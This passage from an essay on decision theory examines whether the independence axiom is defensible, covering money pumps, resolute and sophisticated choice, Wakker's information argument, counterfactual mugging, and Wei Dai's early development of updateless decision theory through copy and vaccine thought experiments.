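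| Resolute | Refuses both offers: 1 | Pays once and keeps the million: 0.995 |

The sophisticated chooser foresees that it would buy the ticket back, so it escapes the second trader but can't get the certain million, even at a price it would gladly pay. The resolute chooser pays the second trader $5,000, but it gets something it could not have had for free, so the trader hasn't used it as a money pump.

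An agent with the same utilities that maximises expected utility pays neither trader. It prefers the ticket both before the draw and after a blue card is drawn, so it takes the first trader's free swap and keeps the ticket when it meets the second.

### Paying not to look

A sophisticated chooser would pay up to $9,900 to avoid seeing the colour of the card, for the same reason it would pay the first trader that much to leave. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that every violation of independence creates a situation like this.

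Suppose someone prefers Y to X but prefers the mixture of X and C to the same mixture of Y and C. Before choosing between the two mixtures, she can learn for free whether chance has selected C. If she learns that it has not, she will choose Y, so accepting the information gives her the mixture of Y and C. She therefore declines it and chooses the mixture of X and C, which she prefers. Someone who never turns down free information must therefore satisfy independence, provided that she can compare all lotteries and has transitive preferences.

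People have ordinary reasons for not wanting to know things, such as fear or a wish to avoid responsibility. Wakker would include these reasons in the description of the problem. He assumes that the information changes the agent's probabilities but not her desires. He concedes that this can make the argument look circular, because its defender can always answer an apparent counterexample by saying that the information changed something other than her probabilities. He suggests that one might then read the paper more as a proposal about how to set up decision theory than as a proof that independence is right.

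A referee objected that the argument tacitly assumed dynamic consistency. Wakker answered that it assumes only that the agent can foresee what she will choose. She might like to commit in advance to taking X, but she has no way to.

An updateless agent doesn't need a commitment device, since it does what its policy prescribes. Seeing the colour only adds to the policies it can choose from, because it can still use any policy that ignores the colour. Free information therefore can't lower the score of its best policy, as long as nobody else reacts to the agent's looking.

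### Both of Allais's choices in one tree

Someone with the common Allais preferences may have no preference between the million and the ticket when she considers them alone, in which case the first trader has no reversal to exploit. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) covers this case too, by generalising an argument that Howard Raiffa published in 1968.

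A fair coin decides which of Allais's two choices the agent faces. On heads it faces the first, which includes the certain million, and on tails the second, where both options will probably pay nothing. Taking the certain million on heads costs $5,000, as does taking the chance of $5 million on tails. The agent with squared weights pays in either case. After the charge, it scores the certain million at 0.995 and the other option on heads at 0.9901, and it scores the chance of $5 million at about 0.0150 and the other option on tails at about 0.0121.

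Before the toss, an agent that will pay in both cases has a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, less $5,000 whatever happens. An agent that will refuse in both cases has the same chances and keeps the $5,000. So the agent that pays follows a plan that even a very cautious person should reject. Gustafsson points out that Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger dominance principle than his argument needs.

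The argument also relies on the principle that an agent, at any point it can reach, must not follow a plan when another available plan leads to a lottery it prefers. The agent with the Allais preferences can't satisfy this principle both before and after the toss. In his later book, Gustafsson turns the tree into a money pump by letting a trader ask for a smaller fee before the toss, in return for making no further offers. A sophisticated chooser pays that fee to avoid the larger one.

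The scores look different to an agent that chooses among whole policies before the toss:

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Pay on heads and on tails | 0.3000 |
| Pay on tails only | 0.3035 |
| Refuse both times | 0.3050 |
| Pay on heads only | **0.3065** |

The updateless agent with squared weights takes the certain million on heads and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million on tails. We would expect the same choices from someone who satisfies independence and prefers the million to the ticket. The agent has Allais's preferences when it faces his two choices separately, but it doesn't choose as he predicted when both are in the same tree.

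### Why choosing a policy stops the pump

In a money pump, an agent ends up following a plan that gives it the same outcome in every case as refusing every offer, minus a payment. An agent that compares whole policies considers both this plan and the plan of refusing every offer. If it always prefers a lottery to the same lottery minus a payment, it ranks refusing above the losing plan, so a trader can't get it to follow the losing plan.

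This requires an agent that knows the tree and carries out the policy it ranks best. There must also be a best-ranked policy, which an agent with cyclic preferences might lack. The agent with squared weights meets these conditions and still violates independence.

Kendiukhov's central claim about exploitation is therefore right, at least for agents of this kind. In *On The Independence Axiom*, he infers from Hammond's argument that satisfying independence is sufficient to protect an agent from exploitation but not necessary, because an agent can give up separability and stay dynamically consistent. But independence is sufficient only if the agent's utilities don't change from one choice to the next.

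The first version of the essay also said that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the comments that this is false on the usual definition. A sophisticated chooser that violates independence sometimes has to settle for a plan that is worse than another in every case, so it pays for something it could have kept for free. The first trader's $5,000 is an example. Kendiukhov agreed and added a footnote saying that sophisticated choice "is really exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not".

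The correction also affects the rest of Kendiukhov's argument. He told another reader that the sophisticated chooser has dynamic consistency, since it never makes a plan that it won't carry out. If that is all dynamic consistency means, it doesn't protect an agent from money pumps, because the sophisticated chooser has it and can still be pumped. The protection comes from a stronger condition, that the agent carries out the plan it would rank best if it could rely on itself to carry out any plan.

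One commenter tried to show that a sophisticated chooser could lose everything. He used Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue someone from the desert only if he foresees that she will pay him $100 once she reaches the city. A sophisticated chooser knows that she won't pay once she is safe. A trader sells her a contract that rewards her for paying the driver, and charges her almost everything her life is worth to her. The trader then promises her, for free, a slightly larger reward for not paying. This cancels the contract's effect, so he sells her another. A second commenter objected that the scheme works only if she fails every time to expect the next free reward. A trader could ruin any agent that kept making mistakes like that, including one that maximises expected utility. The first commenter accepted this.

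### Acting against a present preference

Thornley also objected to resolute choice, using an argument from Gustafsson's book. When the card is blue, the resolute agent keeps the million. If it still prefers the ticket, it acts against its own preference, which seems irrational. If making the plan has led it to prefer the million, it has given up the preferences it was meant to defend.

A resolute agent might say it has a good reason to act against its preference, since being resolute gave it a score of 1 instead of 0.9901. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason to have a plan before the draw. Once a blue card has been drawn, the agent is choosing only between the million and the ticket, and it prefers the ticket.

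An agent that changes its preferences escapes the trader, but Gustafsson writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Having to drop its preferences to stay safe suggests that something was wrong with them. He adds that if the agent can change its preferences at will, the tree should include that option. One can then describe a tree in which the change costs the agent more than the trader's $5,000, so the agent pays the trader. He makes the same point about agents that remove their own ability to deviate, as Odysseus did when he sailed past the Sirens tied to the mast.

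The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans. Then "the million, as planned" and "the ticket, against the plan" are different outcomes from the million and the ticket alone, so an agent that chooses between them may not violate independence. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about this for its own sake. The agent adopted the plan to get a better lottery, but that reason no longer applies once it sees a blue card, and whatever it could have had by choosing differently earlier is now a sunk cost.

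Kendiukhov replied to Thornley that the agent neither acts against its preference nor changes it. He was defending an agent that maximises the long-run growth of its wealth, but his reply applies to any agent that ranks whole policies. Such an agent has preferences between whole courses of events, and these are the same before and after the draw. It seems to act against its preference only if we assume that its real preference is the one it would have if the tree began at the blue card.

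With this answer, an updateless agent avoids the dilemma, because seeing a blue card doesn't change how it scores its policies. To show that the agent prefers the ticket, Gustafsson has to assume that it ranks the rest of the tree as it would rank the same lotteries on their own, which is separability again. He defends this assumption by saying that complete outcomes already include everything the agent cares about. But this agent also cares about its overall probability of getting at least $1 million, which no single outcome includes.

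Another commenter thought it odd to worry about money pumps and not about separability, since an agent that gives up separability also forgoes money. The two losses differ somewhat, because the agent that pays the first trader is worse off on every card than it could have been. An agent that keeps the million on a blue card gives up $5 million if the number is 10 or lower, but avoids getting nothing if the number is 11.

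### Surprises, starting points and settled gambles

So far the agent has known the whole tree, but real traders can make offers it didn't expect. Suppose the second trader sells the agent a certain million for $5,000, mentions no further offers, and then comes back if the card is blue to sell it the ticket. A resolute chooser that considered only the offers it knew about has no plan for this. If it judges the new offer afresh, it buys the ticket and ends up where the naive chooser did. It has lost the money, but Gustafsson wouldn't count this against its preferences, because the trader knew something that the agent did not.

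An updateless agent is better protected, because its policy covers every observation it might make, including ones it never stopped to think about. It can ask what the best policy prescribes when a trader turns up unexpectedly on a blue card. Suppose it owns a certain million, and that before the draw it would have given such an offer a probability q if the card was blue. A policy of accepting scores

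(1 − 0.01q)² + (0.1q)²,

which is below 1 for every q above 0 and up to 1. So the agent refuses, however unlikely it thought the offer was.

With these weights, though, the same reasoning makes the agent refuse some excellent offers. Suppose a stranger offers to swap the agent's certain $1 million for a 99.9 per cent chance of $5 million. Beforehand, the agent would have put the chance of receiving this offer at one in a thousand. Judged once the offer has arrived, the gamble scores about 1.996 and the million scores 1. But judged in advance, a policy of accepting adds a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with nothing, which lowers the score by about two millionths. It also adds a chance of nearly one in a thousand of getting $5 million, which raises the score by only about one millionth, because squaring makes a small chance of a gain count for very little. The agent therefore refuses.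 An agent that maximises expected utility would accept, however rare the offer.

If the agent's prior assigned zero probability to an offer, the agent's response to that offer doesn't affect the score of any policy, so the agent needs some other rule to decide what to do.

A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* objected that resolute choice needs a special "time of strategy fixing", which makes sense in toy problems that begin when the game does, but less so elsewhere. The card game can be extended to show how much depends on this. Suppose that before the draw someone tossed a fair coin, with $5 million for the agent on tails and the card game on heads, where a red card again pays $1 million. The coin landed heads and the card is blue. What the agent with squared weights should do now depends on the point from which it ranks its options:

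| When the agent ranks its options | Keep the million if blue | Take the ticket if blue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1.25 | **1.293** |
| After the toss, before the draw | **1** | 0.9901 |
| After seeing the blue card | 1 | **1.65** |

Updateless decision theory uses the earliest of these. This gives a definite answer, but two agents with the same evaluation rule and the same remaining options may then choose differently because one began earlier. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the ticket in all three rows.

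An agent that ranks policies from the start must also keep counting gambles that are already settled. The toss landed heads before the card game began, so the $5 million on tails is out of reach, yet the agent takes the ticket because of that $5 million. It would have to count every earlier gamble that could have changed its fortunes, including a losing lottery ticket from years ago. One commenter remarked that on this view the sunk cost fallacy might not be a fallacy, at least in general. An agent that maximises expected utility can forget such gambles in these trees, because they cancel out when it compares policies. If the agent with squared weights forgets the toss, it will keep the million.

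## Paying for a coin toss already lost

An agent that maximises expected utility can ignore a settled gamble only if its present choice had no influence on what that gamble would have paid. Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the best-known case where the choice does have such an influence. Omega, a reliable predictor that never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

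Nesov removes the usual reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it gains nothing from a reputation for paying. It had no chance to commit itself before the toss, for instance by signing a contract that costs it $1,000 if it refuses. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all parallel worlds, so the agent can't count on one where it landed heads. If the agent pays, it loses $100 and gets nothing in return.

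### What paying is worth before and after the toss

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the agent's utility is proportional to money.

| Policy | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) | Expected value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | **$4,950** | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | **$0** |

The updateless agent pays, but agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that these agents would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. They maximise expected utility and never change their utilities, yet they are dynamically inconsistent. For such agents, stable utilities guarantee dynamic consistency only in decision trees where choices in one branch don't affect payoffs in another.

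The difference between the two policies before the toss has two parts:

1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $10,000 = −$50 + $5,000.

The −$50 is the loss after tails multiplied by the probability of tails. The $5,000 arises because the policy for tails affects the prize after heads. Without that effect, the −$50 would be the whole difference.

Updateless decision theory can still favor paying when Omega is an imperfect predictor. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability a, whatever the agent would do. On heads, the agent then gets the prize with probability a if it would have paid on tails and 1 − a if it would have refused. The expected value of paying minus that of refusing is therefore −$50 + (2a − 1) × $5,000, which is positive whenever a is above 0.505. If Omega only guesses, the prize no longer depends on the policy, so the updateless agent keeps its $100.

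### Why it looks like a violation, and why it isn't one

Let A be the loss of $100 and B be no change. An agent that faces only these two options prefers B. After tails, these are again the only options, but the updateless agent chooses A because of what would have happened on heads. Independence seems to forbid this kind of influence.

In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Wei Dai recalls arguing in 2009 that uncertainty about one's own place in the world does not satisfy the axiom. Nesov replied that the point extends to more general kinds of uncertainty, and Dai wrote up UDT two months later, partly as a result. Kendiukhov makes a similar connection in his essay, writing that an updateless agent evaluates its policy for heads and tails as a whole, so the value of an action after one outcome depends on what the policy does after the other.

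That is a fair description of the agent that meets Omega. But independence restricts only how the agent ranks lotteries. One branch can matter to another because of that ranking, as with the squared weights, or because of how someone else responds to the agent's policy.

The policy of paying produces the lottery 1/2 A + 1/2 G, where G is a gain of $10,000, and the policy of refusing produces B for certain. To test the axiom with an even chance, we need to compare 1/2 A + 1/2 C with 1/2 B + 1/2 C, with the same C in both. The policies in Nesov's case share no outcome, so no outcome in them can serve as C. If we supply a common C, an agent that maximises expected dollars always values the mixture with A at $50 less than the mixture with B. It therefore prefers B to A, both alone and in every such mixture, as the axiom requires.

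We can confirm this by changing one rule so that Omega pays the $10,000 on heads whatever the agent would have done on tails.

| Policy, with a fixed heads prize | Expected value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | **$5,000** | **$0** |

Paying is worth the same as in Nesov's version, but refusing is now worth $5,000 instead of nothing. The updateless agent therefore refuses, and so does an agent that updates.

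The agent with squared weights would refuse here too. If it applies its weights to dollars, paying scores −100 + 1/4 × 10,100 = 2,425 and refusing scores 1/4 × 10,000 = 2,500. Refusing leaves an agent $100 better off on tails and no worse off on heads, so an agent will refuse under any rule that favours better odds of more money. Therefore only the link between the policy and the prize, not a violation of independence, can explain why such an agent pays Omega in the original game.

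We can also infer little about an agent's evaluation rule from its answer to Omega. In the original game, the agent with squared weights pays, because it scores paying at 2,425 and refusing at 0. An agent that weights each extra dollar by the seventh power of its chance would score paying at −100 + 1/128 × 10,100, or about −21, and would refuse. Both agents violate independence and choose whole policies in advance.

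A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* held that an updateless agent obeys independence when choosing a policy, and suggested that it violates only "common sense independence". The commenter compared this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. The agent may also take an open box containing $1,000. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 behind, which seems to violate the common-sense rule of choosing the best option. The commenter argued that it can likewise violate what a causal decision theorist would call independence.

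This common-sense independence is separability, the premise Wakker's proof uses to move from its first situation to its second. The trees in that proof have no cross-branch effects, because C is the same whatever the agent would do. An updateless agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choice in all five of Wakker's situations.

Kendiukhov says in a footnote that he is attacking independence as people apply it, with outcomes such as money or lives saved, and not a version that can be defended against any counterexample by redescribing the outcomes. This doesn't help his claim about updateless agents, because the outcomes in Nesov's case are plain sums of money and the axiom still holds.

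### A version in which refusing always loses

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can say that she did well in the only situation she faced. She can't say this in a symmetric version of the game, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays her $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
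| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

Once the coin has landed heads, the prize depends on what the agent would have done on tails. A causal decision theorist concludes that paying now would only waste $100, and she would reason the same way on tails. She therefore gets nothing, although a policy of paying whichever way the coin landed would have given her $9,900 for certain. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

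A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* offered a variant, the refined counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, as a concrete challenge to the axiom. Kendiukhov replied that it mainly challenges causal decision theory, because Omega's prediction correlates the branches and so the case belongs with Newcomb's problem more than with pure violations of independence. This seems right, but the same is true of Nesov's original case, which weakens the essay's use of updateless agents as evidence against the axiom.

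An agent may not need to be updateless to pay in the symmetric version. If it treats its own choices as evidence, paying on heads is a good sign that it would have paid on tails, since the two situations mirror each other. It can therefore expect the $10,000. The same reasoning fails in Nesov's version, because after tails there is no prize to expect. So an agent could consistently pay in the symmetric version and refuse in Nesov's.

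### When updating is justified

Updating can cost an agent $9,900 for certain, so what justifies it elsewhere? Wei Dai asked this in the title of a 2009 post, *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*, and economists have a precise answer for ordinary decision trees. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from a set of axioms. The core of the result is that an agent that maximises expected utility at every decision point and ignores what can no longer happen is dynamically consistent exactly when it keeps the same utilities and updates by Bayes's rule.

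Ghirardato works in Savage's framework, in which one can change what an act yields on tails without changing what it yields on heads. Omega makes this impossible, because an agent that changes its answer on tails also changes its prize on heads. Dynamic consistency then requires the agent to pay, while separability requires it to refuse, so it has to give up one of them. The theorem doesn't determine which.

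### The agent that has already seen tails

Readers of Nesov's post immediately argued about this. One commenter asked people to imagine Omega saying that it would have given them $10,000, but that they had refused to pay $100 when it simulated asking them. The commenter argued that they would then wish they were the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person requires paying when asked. Another commenter objected that the coin had already landed, so the two outcomes were no longer equally likely and paying could not make the $10,000 any more likely.

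Many philosophers share the second commenter's view. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz reports that most philosophers don't seem to believe in rational norms that connect past beliefs directly to present ones. They think that a person's beliefs should fit the evidence she has now, and that her past beliefs matter only as part of that evidence. Schwarz finds this extremely implausible. In a journal article, he argues against a doctrine of this kind and lists the philosopher Brian Hedden among those who endorse it.

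DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view, known as time-slice rationality, to argue against both UDT and the idea that rationality requires dynamic consistency. On this view, a person before the toss and the same person after it are two decision-makers. They mostly share their values, but they have different evidence, and neither has authority over the other. The later one needs to consider the earlier one only as another agent it might have to coordinate with. If their choices together guarantee a loss, that doesn't make either choice irrational, because neither decision-maker chose the whole sequence.

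DiGiovanni's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see what is in both boxes. Beforehand, it would be good to be an agent that will take only one box. But once the agent has seen the contents, it can't change them, and it gains nothing by leaving the smaller sum behind. A defender of UDT might reply that the agent is choosing a policy, and that taking one box is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that this is true only relative to a prior under which the contents are uncertain. The agent now knows the contents, so ranking policies by that prior assumes that updatelessness is correct.

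The time-slice view still allows for commitments. If the earlier self can bind the later one, for instance by changing what the later one will want, it should. But merely intending to take one box doesn't bind the later self, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. DiGiovanni discusses a remark by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly rig up a bomb that blows off her arm unless she pays the driver, so why not skip the bomb and just pay him in the city? DiGiovanni thinks this is like asking the same question about the hitchhiker's mother. Suppose the mother values her daughter's life as much as her daughter does, and finds her safe in the city with the driver. If the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5, she has no reason to do it.

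Nesov's case suits this objection well. A resolute chooser carries out a plan it made earlier, but this agent never made one, because it hadn't heard of the game until the coin had landed. UDT requires it to honour a commitment it would have made given the chance. DiGiovanni grants that it may be useful to convince oneself in advance that updatelessness is rational. The doubt is whether this extends to cases where no earlier self existed that would have wanted the commitment. People may also overrate their intentions. Someone who could have decided otherwise was never really committed, and may give up the money without getting the benefits of commitment.

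The time-slice objection to UDT is hard to combine with a money-pump defence of the independence axiom. Money-pump arguments treat a loss spread over several choices as a sign of a flaw in the agent's preferences. But if the agent before the draw and the agent after it are separate decision-makers, a fee that the earlier one pays to avoid the later one's choice need not count against the preferences of either. Hammond's and Wakker's arguments for the axiom face a similar difficulty because they assume dynamic consistency. DiGiovanni is sceptical of both kinds of argument.

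### Judging the agent as a whole

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, defends a more updateless view. In *Coherent Care*, he treats a decision theory as a design for an agent. A decision problem takes the agent's whole way of deciding as input, uses it at one or more points, and returns a result. A good design does well on average over the whole problem. By that standard an agent should pay Omega, since agents that pay average $4,950 and agents that refuse average nothing. DiGiovanni's reply applies here too, because this average uses the probabilities from before the toss.

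Demski's other argument starts from the idea that the parts of an agent mostly serve common purposes, rather than from an average. A shark's skin helps it glide, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Good advice for a single agent likewise shouldn't put its decision points in conflict. Under one test he considers, a way of deciding fails if another would be better according to the preferences at every decision point. Refusing to pay after either result fails this test in the symmetric game, because the agent that has seen heads and the agent that has seen tails would both rather get $9,900 than nothing.

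In Nesov's original game, though, refusing to pay passes the test, because Omega asks for money only on tails, and an agent that has updated on tails prefers to refuse. Demski says this test isn't the only way to spell out his idea, but a defender of paying in the original game needs a further argument, such as one from the average payoff over heads and tails.

The agent may also be unsure whether the coin really landed tails. Demski considers a stricter standard for decision problems, under which a predictor may imagine only agents that know they might be imaginary. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be facing a real request on tails or to be part of Omega's prediction on heads. If it cares about the money its real counterpart receives, paying is worth 1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $10,000 = $4,950 even after it has updated on being asked, so it can pay without being updateless.

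### Where the probabilities come from

Without this device, the $4,950 depends on giving a probability of 1/2 to heads when the agent knows that the coin landed tails. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where that number comes from. The obvious answer is that Omega says the coin was fair. But Nesov also says the coin is deterministic, so someone who knew enough about it could have been sure of tails before the toss. If the agent's prior gives tails a probability t, paying is the better policy when

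(1 − t) × $10,000 > t × $100,

which holds if t is below about 0.990. An agent whose prior was more confident of tails than that refuses. *Open-minded updatelessness* uses the name "time 0" for the perspective from which an agent decides to go updateless, and in Nesov's game the agent's decision can depend on what it knew at time 0. The independence axiom holds either way. If the heads prize is fixed, paying comes out worse by t × $100, whatever t is.

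Commenters on Nesov's post showed another way the prior matters. They imagined a second predictor, No-mega, that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 as a policy, and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. (One commenter put the threshold at 9/29, or about 0.31, but assumed that Omega asks for $1,000.) Once the agent has met Omega, it knows it isn't facing No-mega, but an updateless agent still chooses its policy as if it didn't know which one it would meet.

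*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that this makes a bad prior much more dangerous, because an updateless agent may keep following a foolish strategy for ever, whereas an agent that updates has some hope of correcting its mistakes. An updateless agent that maximises expected utility faces this danger only where there are cross-branch effects, since otherwise it acts as an updating agent would. Where there are such effects, it can keep giving up real money for gains in branches that are significantly probable only under a mistaken prior.

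According to the same essay, updateless decision theorists also disagree about how far back the agent should go. One answer is that it should go back to before it existed, since others may have reasoned about its behaviour when deciding whether to create it. It would then have to choose its policy knowing almost nothing about the universe. Dai's version of UDT also ranks policies using the agent's earlier beliefs about mathematics, so a mathematical error at the start could mislead the agent permanently.

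As an alternative, the essay suggests applying evidential decision theory to the choice of policies. The agent uses everything it knows now to decide which commitments to make from now on. If it had expected Omega's game, it would have committed to paying. If it had never considered such games until the coin landed tails, it would have no commitment to keep and would refuse. But if the agent can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it may make its commitments while it still knows almost nothing, and then it has many of UDT's problems.

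Demski accepts that the need for a prior is "a real cost of UDT". Evidential decision theory requires only the agent's present beliefs and utilities, and causal decision theory adds information about causes, but UDT also requires the agent's beliefs from before it observed anything. He suggests that the agent's state might include the prior alongside its updated beliefs. The agent could then revise its view of which prior to use as it learns, without simply forgetting the branches it has ruled out.

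## Copies and a forgetful driver

In the cases so far, the agent was unsure which of several possible worlds it lived in. An agent can also know everything about its world and still not know where or when it is in that world. Philosophers call this indexical uncertainty. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Wei Dai argued that the axiom doesn't seem to make sense for this kind of uncertainty.

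Dai accepted the axiom for ordinary uncertainty. If p is the probability that some possible world is the actual one, independence means that what the agent prefers to happen in that world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. That seems reasonable when only one of the worlds is actual. But two places in the same world are both actual, and what happens in one can affect what the agent wants to happen in the other.

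### The vaccine game

In Dai's example, someone copies the agent while it sleeps. The original and the clone wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. The agent wants at least one of the two to get a vaccine that works.

Dai gave no probabilities, so suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and that each is equally likely to work. The copies think alike and see the same things, so they press the same button.

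| Button both copies press | Vaccine A works (1/2) | Vaccine B works (1/2) | Chance that someone is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both protected | Nobody protected | 1/2 |
| B | Nobody protected | Both protected | 1/2 |
| C | Original protected | Clone protected | **1** |

The agent should obviously press C, yet this looks like a violation of independence. Neither copy knows whether it is the original, so each can assign a probability of 1/2 to being the original. Pressing C then seems to offer an even chance of "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B", while each of the other two buttons offers one of these for certain, so the agent appears to prefer the mixture to both of its parts.

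No agent that satisfies independence and can compare the two vaccines could have that preference. If it preferred vaccine A to vaccine B, independence would preserve that ranking when each was mixed with an even chance of vaccine A, so it would also prefer vaccine A to the mixture. The same argument applies if it preferred vaccine B. If it was indifferent between them, the mixture would be exactly as good as either.

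But as Dai himself pointed out, "I get vaccine A" is not a complete outcome, because the agent also cares about what the other copy gets. The agent prefers vaccine B if the other copy gets A, and vaccine A if the other copy gets B, so "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own. When both copies press A, both get vaccine A, but when both press C, one gets vaccine A and the other gets vaccine B. Pressing C is therefore not a mixture of pressing A and pressing B.

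To get a real mixture, the copies could watch the same coin and both press A on heads and B on tails. They would always get the same vaccine, and the chance that someone is protected would be 1/2, the same as with either button alone. The agent is indifferent here, as independence requires.

If each copy tosses its own coin, the chance of success rises to 3/4, because someone is protected unless both copies pick the vaccine that doesn't work, which has a probability of 1/4. Tossing separate coins isn't a mixture of the two policies, since the copies press different buttons half the time, which neither policy allows.

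Dai considered describing outcomes for both copies at once, but he noticed that the probability of being the original is then unused, as in the table above. He concluded that an extended decision theory would need to give the probability of being at a location some practical meaning. Until it did, he thought, it wouldn't be completely clear what people were arguing about in puzzles like Sleeping Beauty, where a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, remembers no earlier waking, and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

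That is a reasonable worry about what such probabilities mean, but it isn't a counterexample to the axiom. This answer also doesn't rely on redescribing outcomes in the way Kendiukhov objects to, because the goal Dai gave the agent already concerns both copies.

Dai also worried about cases where an act at one location physically changes the effect of an act at another. A reader of the post gave an example in which the agent enters a room, presses button X or button Y, loses its memory of the visit, and enters again. Button X pays $100 with probability p on each visit. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but pays only once.

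Over both visits, X is worth 2p × $100 and Y is worth (2p − p²) × $150, so X is better whenever p is above 2/3. With p at 0.9, for instance, X is worth $180 and Y $148.50. If one looks at a single visit, independence seems to favour Y for every p, since $150 is better than $100, but this wrongly treats each press of Y as a chance p of $150, when an earlier press may already have taken the prize. An agent that ranks its choices by the total it will collect doesn't violate independence.

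### From single actions to whole strategies

Vladimir Nesov, who had described Omega's coin toss a few months earlier, replied to Dai that the problem wasn't limited to indexical uncertainty. He thought possible worlds could trade with one another, which made the independence axiom an approximation, "adequate for our low-intelligence times".

Nesov's example has two agents, only one of which will exist. If a fair coin lands heads, it creates an agent that values only gold, and if it lands tails, it creates one that values only silver. Each can make 10 units of what it values or 30 units of what the other values. (Nesov used letters instead of numbers.) Before the toss, the expected amounts are 5 units each of gold and silver if each agent works for itself, and 15 units each if each works for the other. Nesov concluded that each agent should work for the other, as in an ordinary trade.

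Another commenter rejected this because the coin has already landed, which is the usual reason for refusing Omega. He added that if possible future states seem to interact, the model represents them wrongly.

His second point helps to separate two questions. The first is whether the agent can rank the policies without breaking the independence axiom. It can, because once we describe what each policy yields on heads and on tails, the lotteries include the interaction. The second is whether the agent should then keep its side of the bargain, which is the dispute about separability that Omega's game also raises. Nesov called his trade a failure of independence, but it threatens separability.

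Dai asked what kind of decision theory could handle these cases. Nesov answered that an agent must compare whole strategies instead of individual actions, so that "there is only one global decision". Indexical uncertainty then constrains strategies by requiring the agent to do the same thing in situations it can't tell apart. In the vaccine game, this rules out having the original press A and the clone press B. Button C achieves the same result without requiring the copies to act differently.

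Nesov wrote that the agent would compare these strategies by expected utility "or some other order to that effect". So how to rank policies was still an open question when policy choice first entered this discussion.

### What Dai wrote up in 2009

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, published about two months after this exchange, Dai described the agent as a program that knows its own source code. Its input contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output. It treats the world as another program that runs it, perhaps in several places, and works out how the world program would run given each possible output. This includes Omega's prediction, which depends on what the agent's program would return.

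Because the agent may not know which program its world is, Dai gave it a list of candidate programs and let it rank complete accounts of what happens in all of them. This ranking doesn't always reduce to probabilities and utilities, but he wrote that it does if the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others. Each program then has a probability, and each way that program could run has a utility.

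The write-up therefore allowed the preferences that independence forbids. If two worlds correspond to the two sides of a fair coin, the agent with squared weights values each pair of results at the worse result plus a quarter of the difference between them. Dai's scheme can describe this agent as easily as one that maximises expected utility.

Dai's scheme did use expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics. The agent may have the code of Omega's prediction program and still be unable to work out how accurate it is. It then has to assign probabilities to the possible answers and average utility over them. Dai's "temporary placeholder" note refers to this step.

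In March 2026, commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai recalled that UDT came partly from asking what happens when one drops independence. He mentioned the placeholder for Garrabrant's benefit, suggesting that it might explain why UDT had been put in terms of expected utility, which Garrabrant found odd. Dai's recollection doesn't show that an updateless agent must violate the axiom, since the 2009 scheme also allows agents that satisfy it.

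The write-up also showed that such an agent can behave like one that updates. An urn contains five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time. Before each draw the agent states a probability of red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the color drawn. Dai's agent chooses the policy with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. That policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, so after one red ball, for example, the agent says 4/9. An agent that updated after each draw would give the same answers.

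### Two numbered copies

The 2009 version, UDT1, still chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai had assumed that this would produce the best overall policy, because the agent takes into account that other instances of itself run the same program. In February 2010 he published a case in which it might not produce the best policy.

Two copies of the agent wake in separate rooms. One sees the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose different letters, each receives $10; otherwise, neither gets anything.

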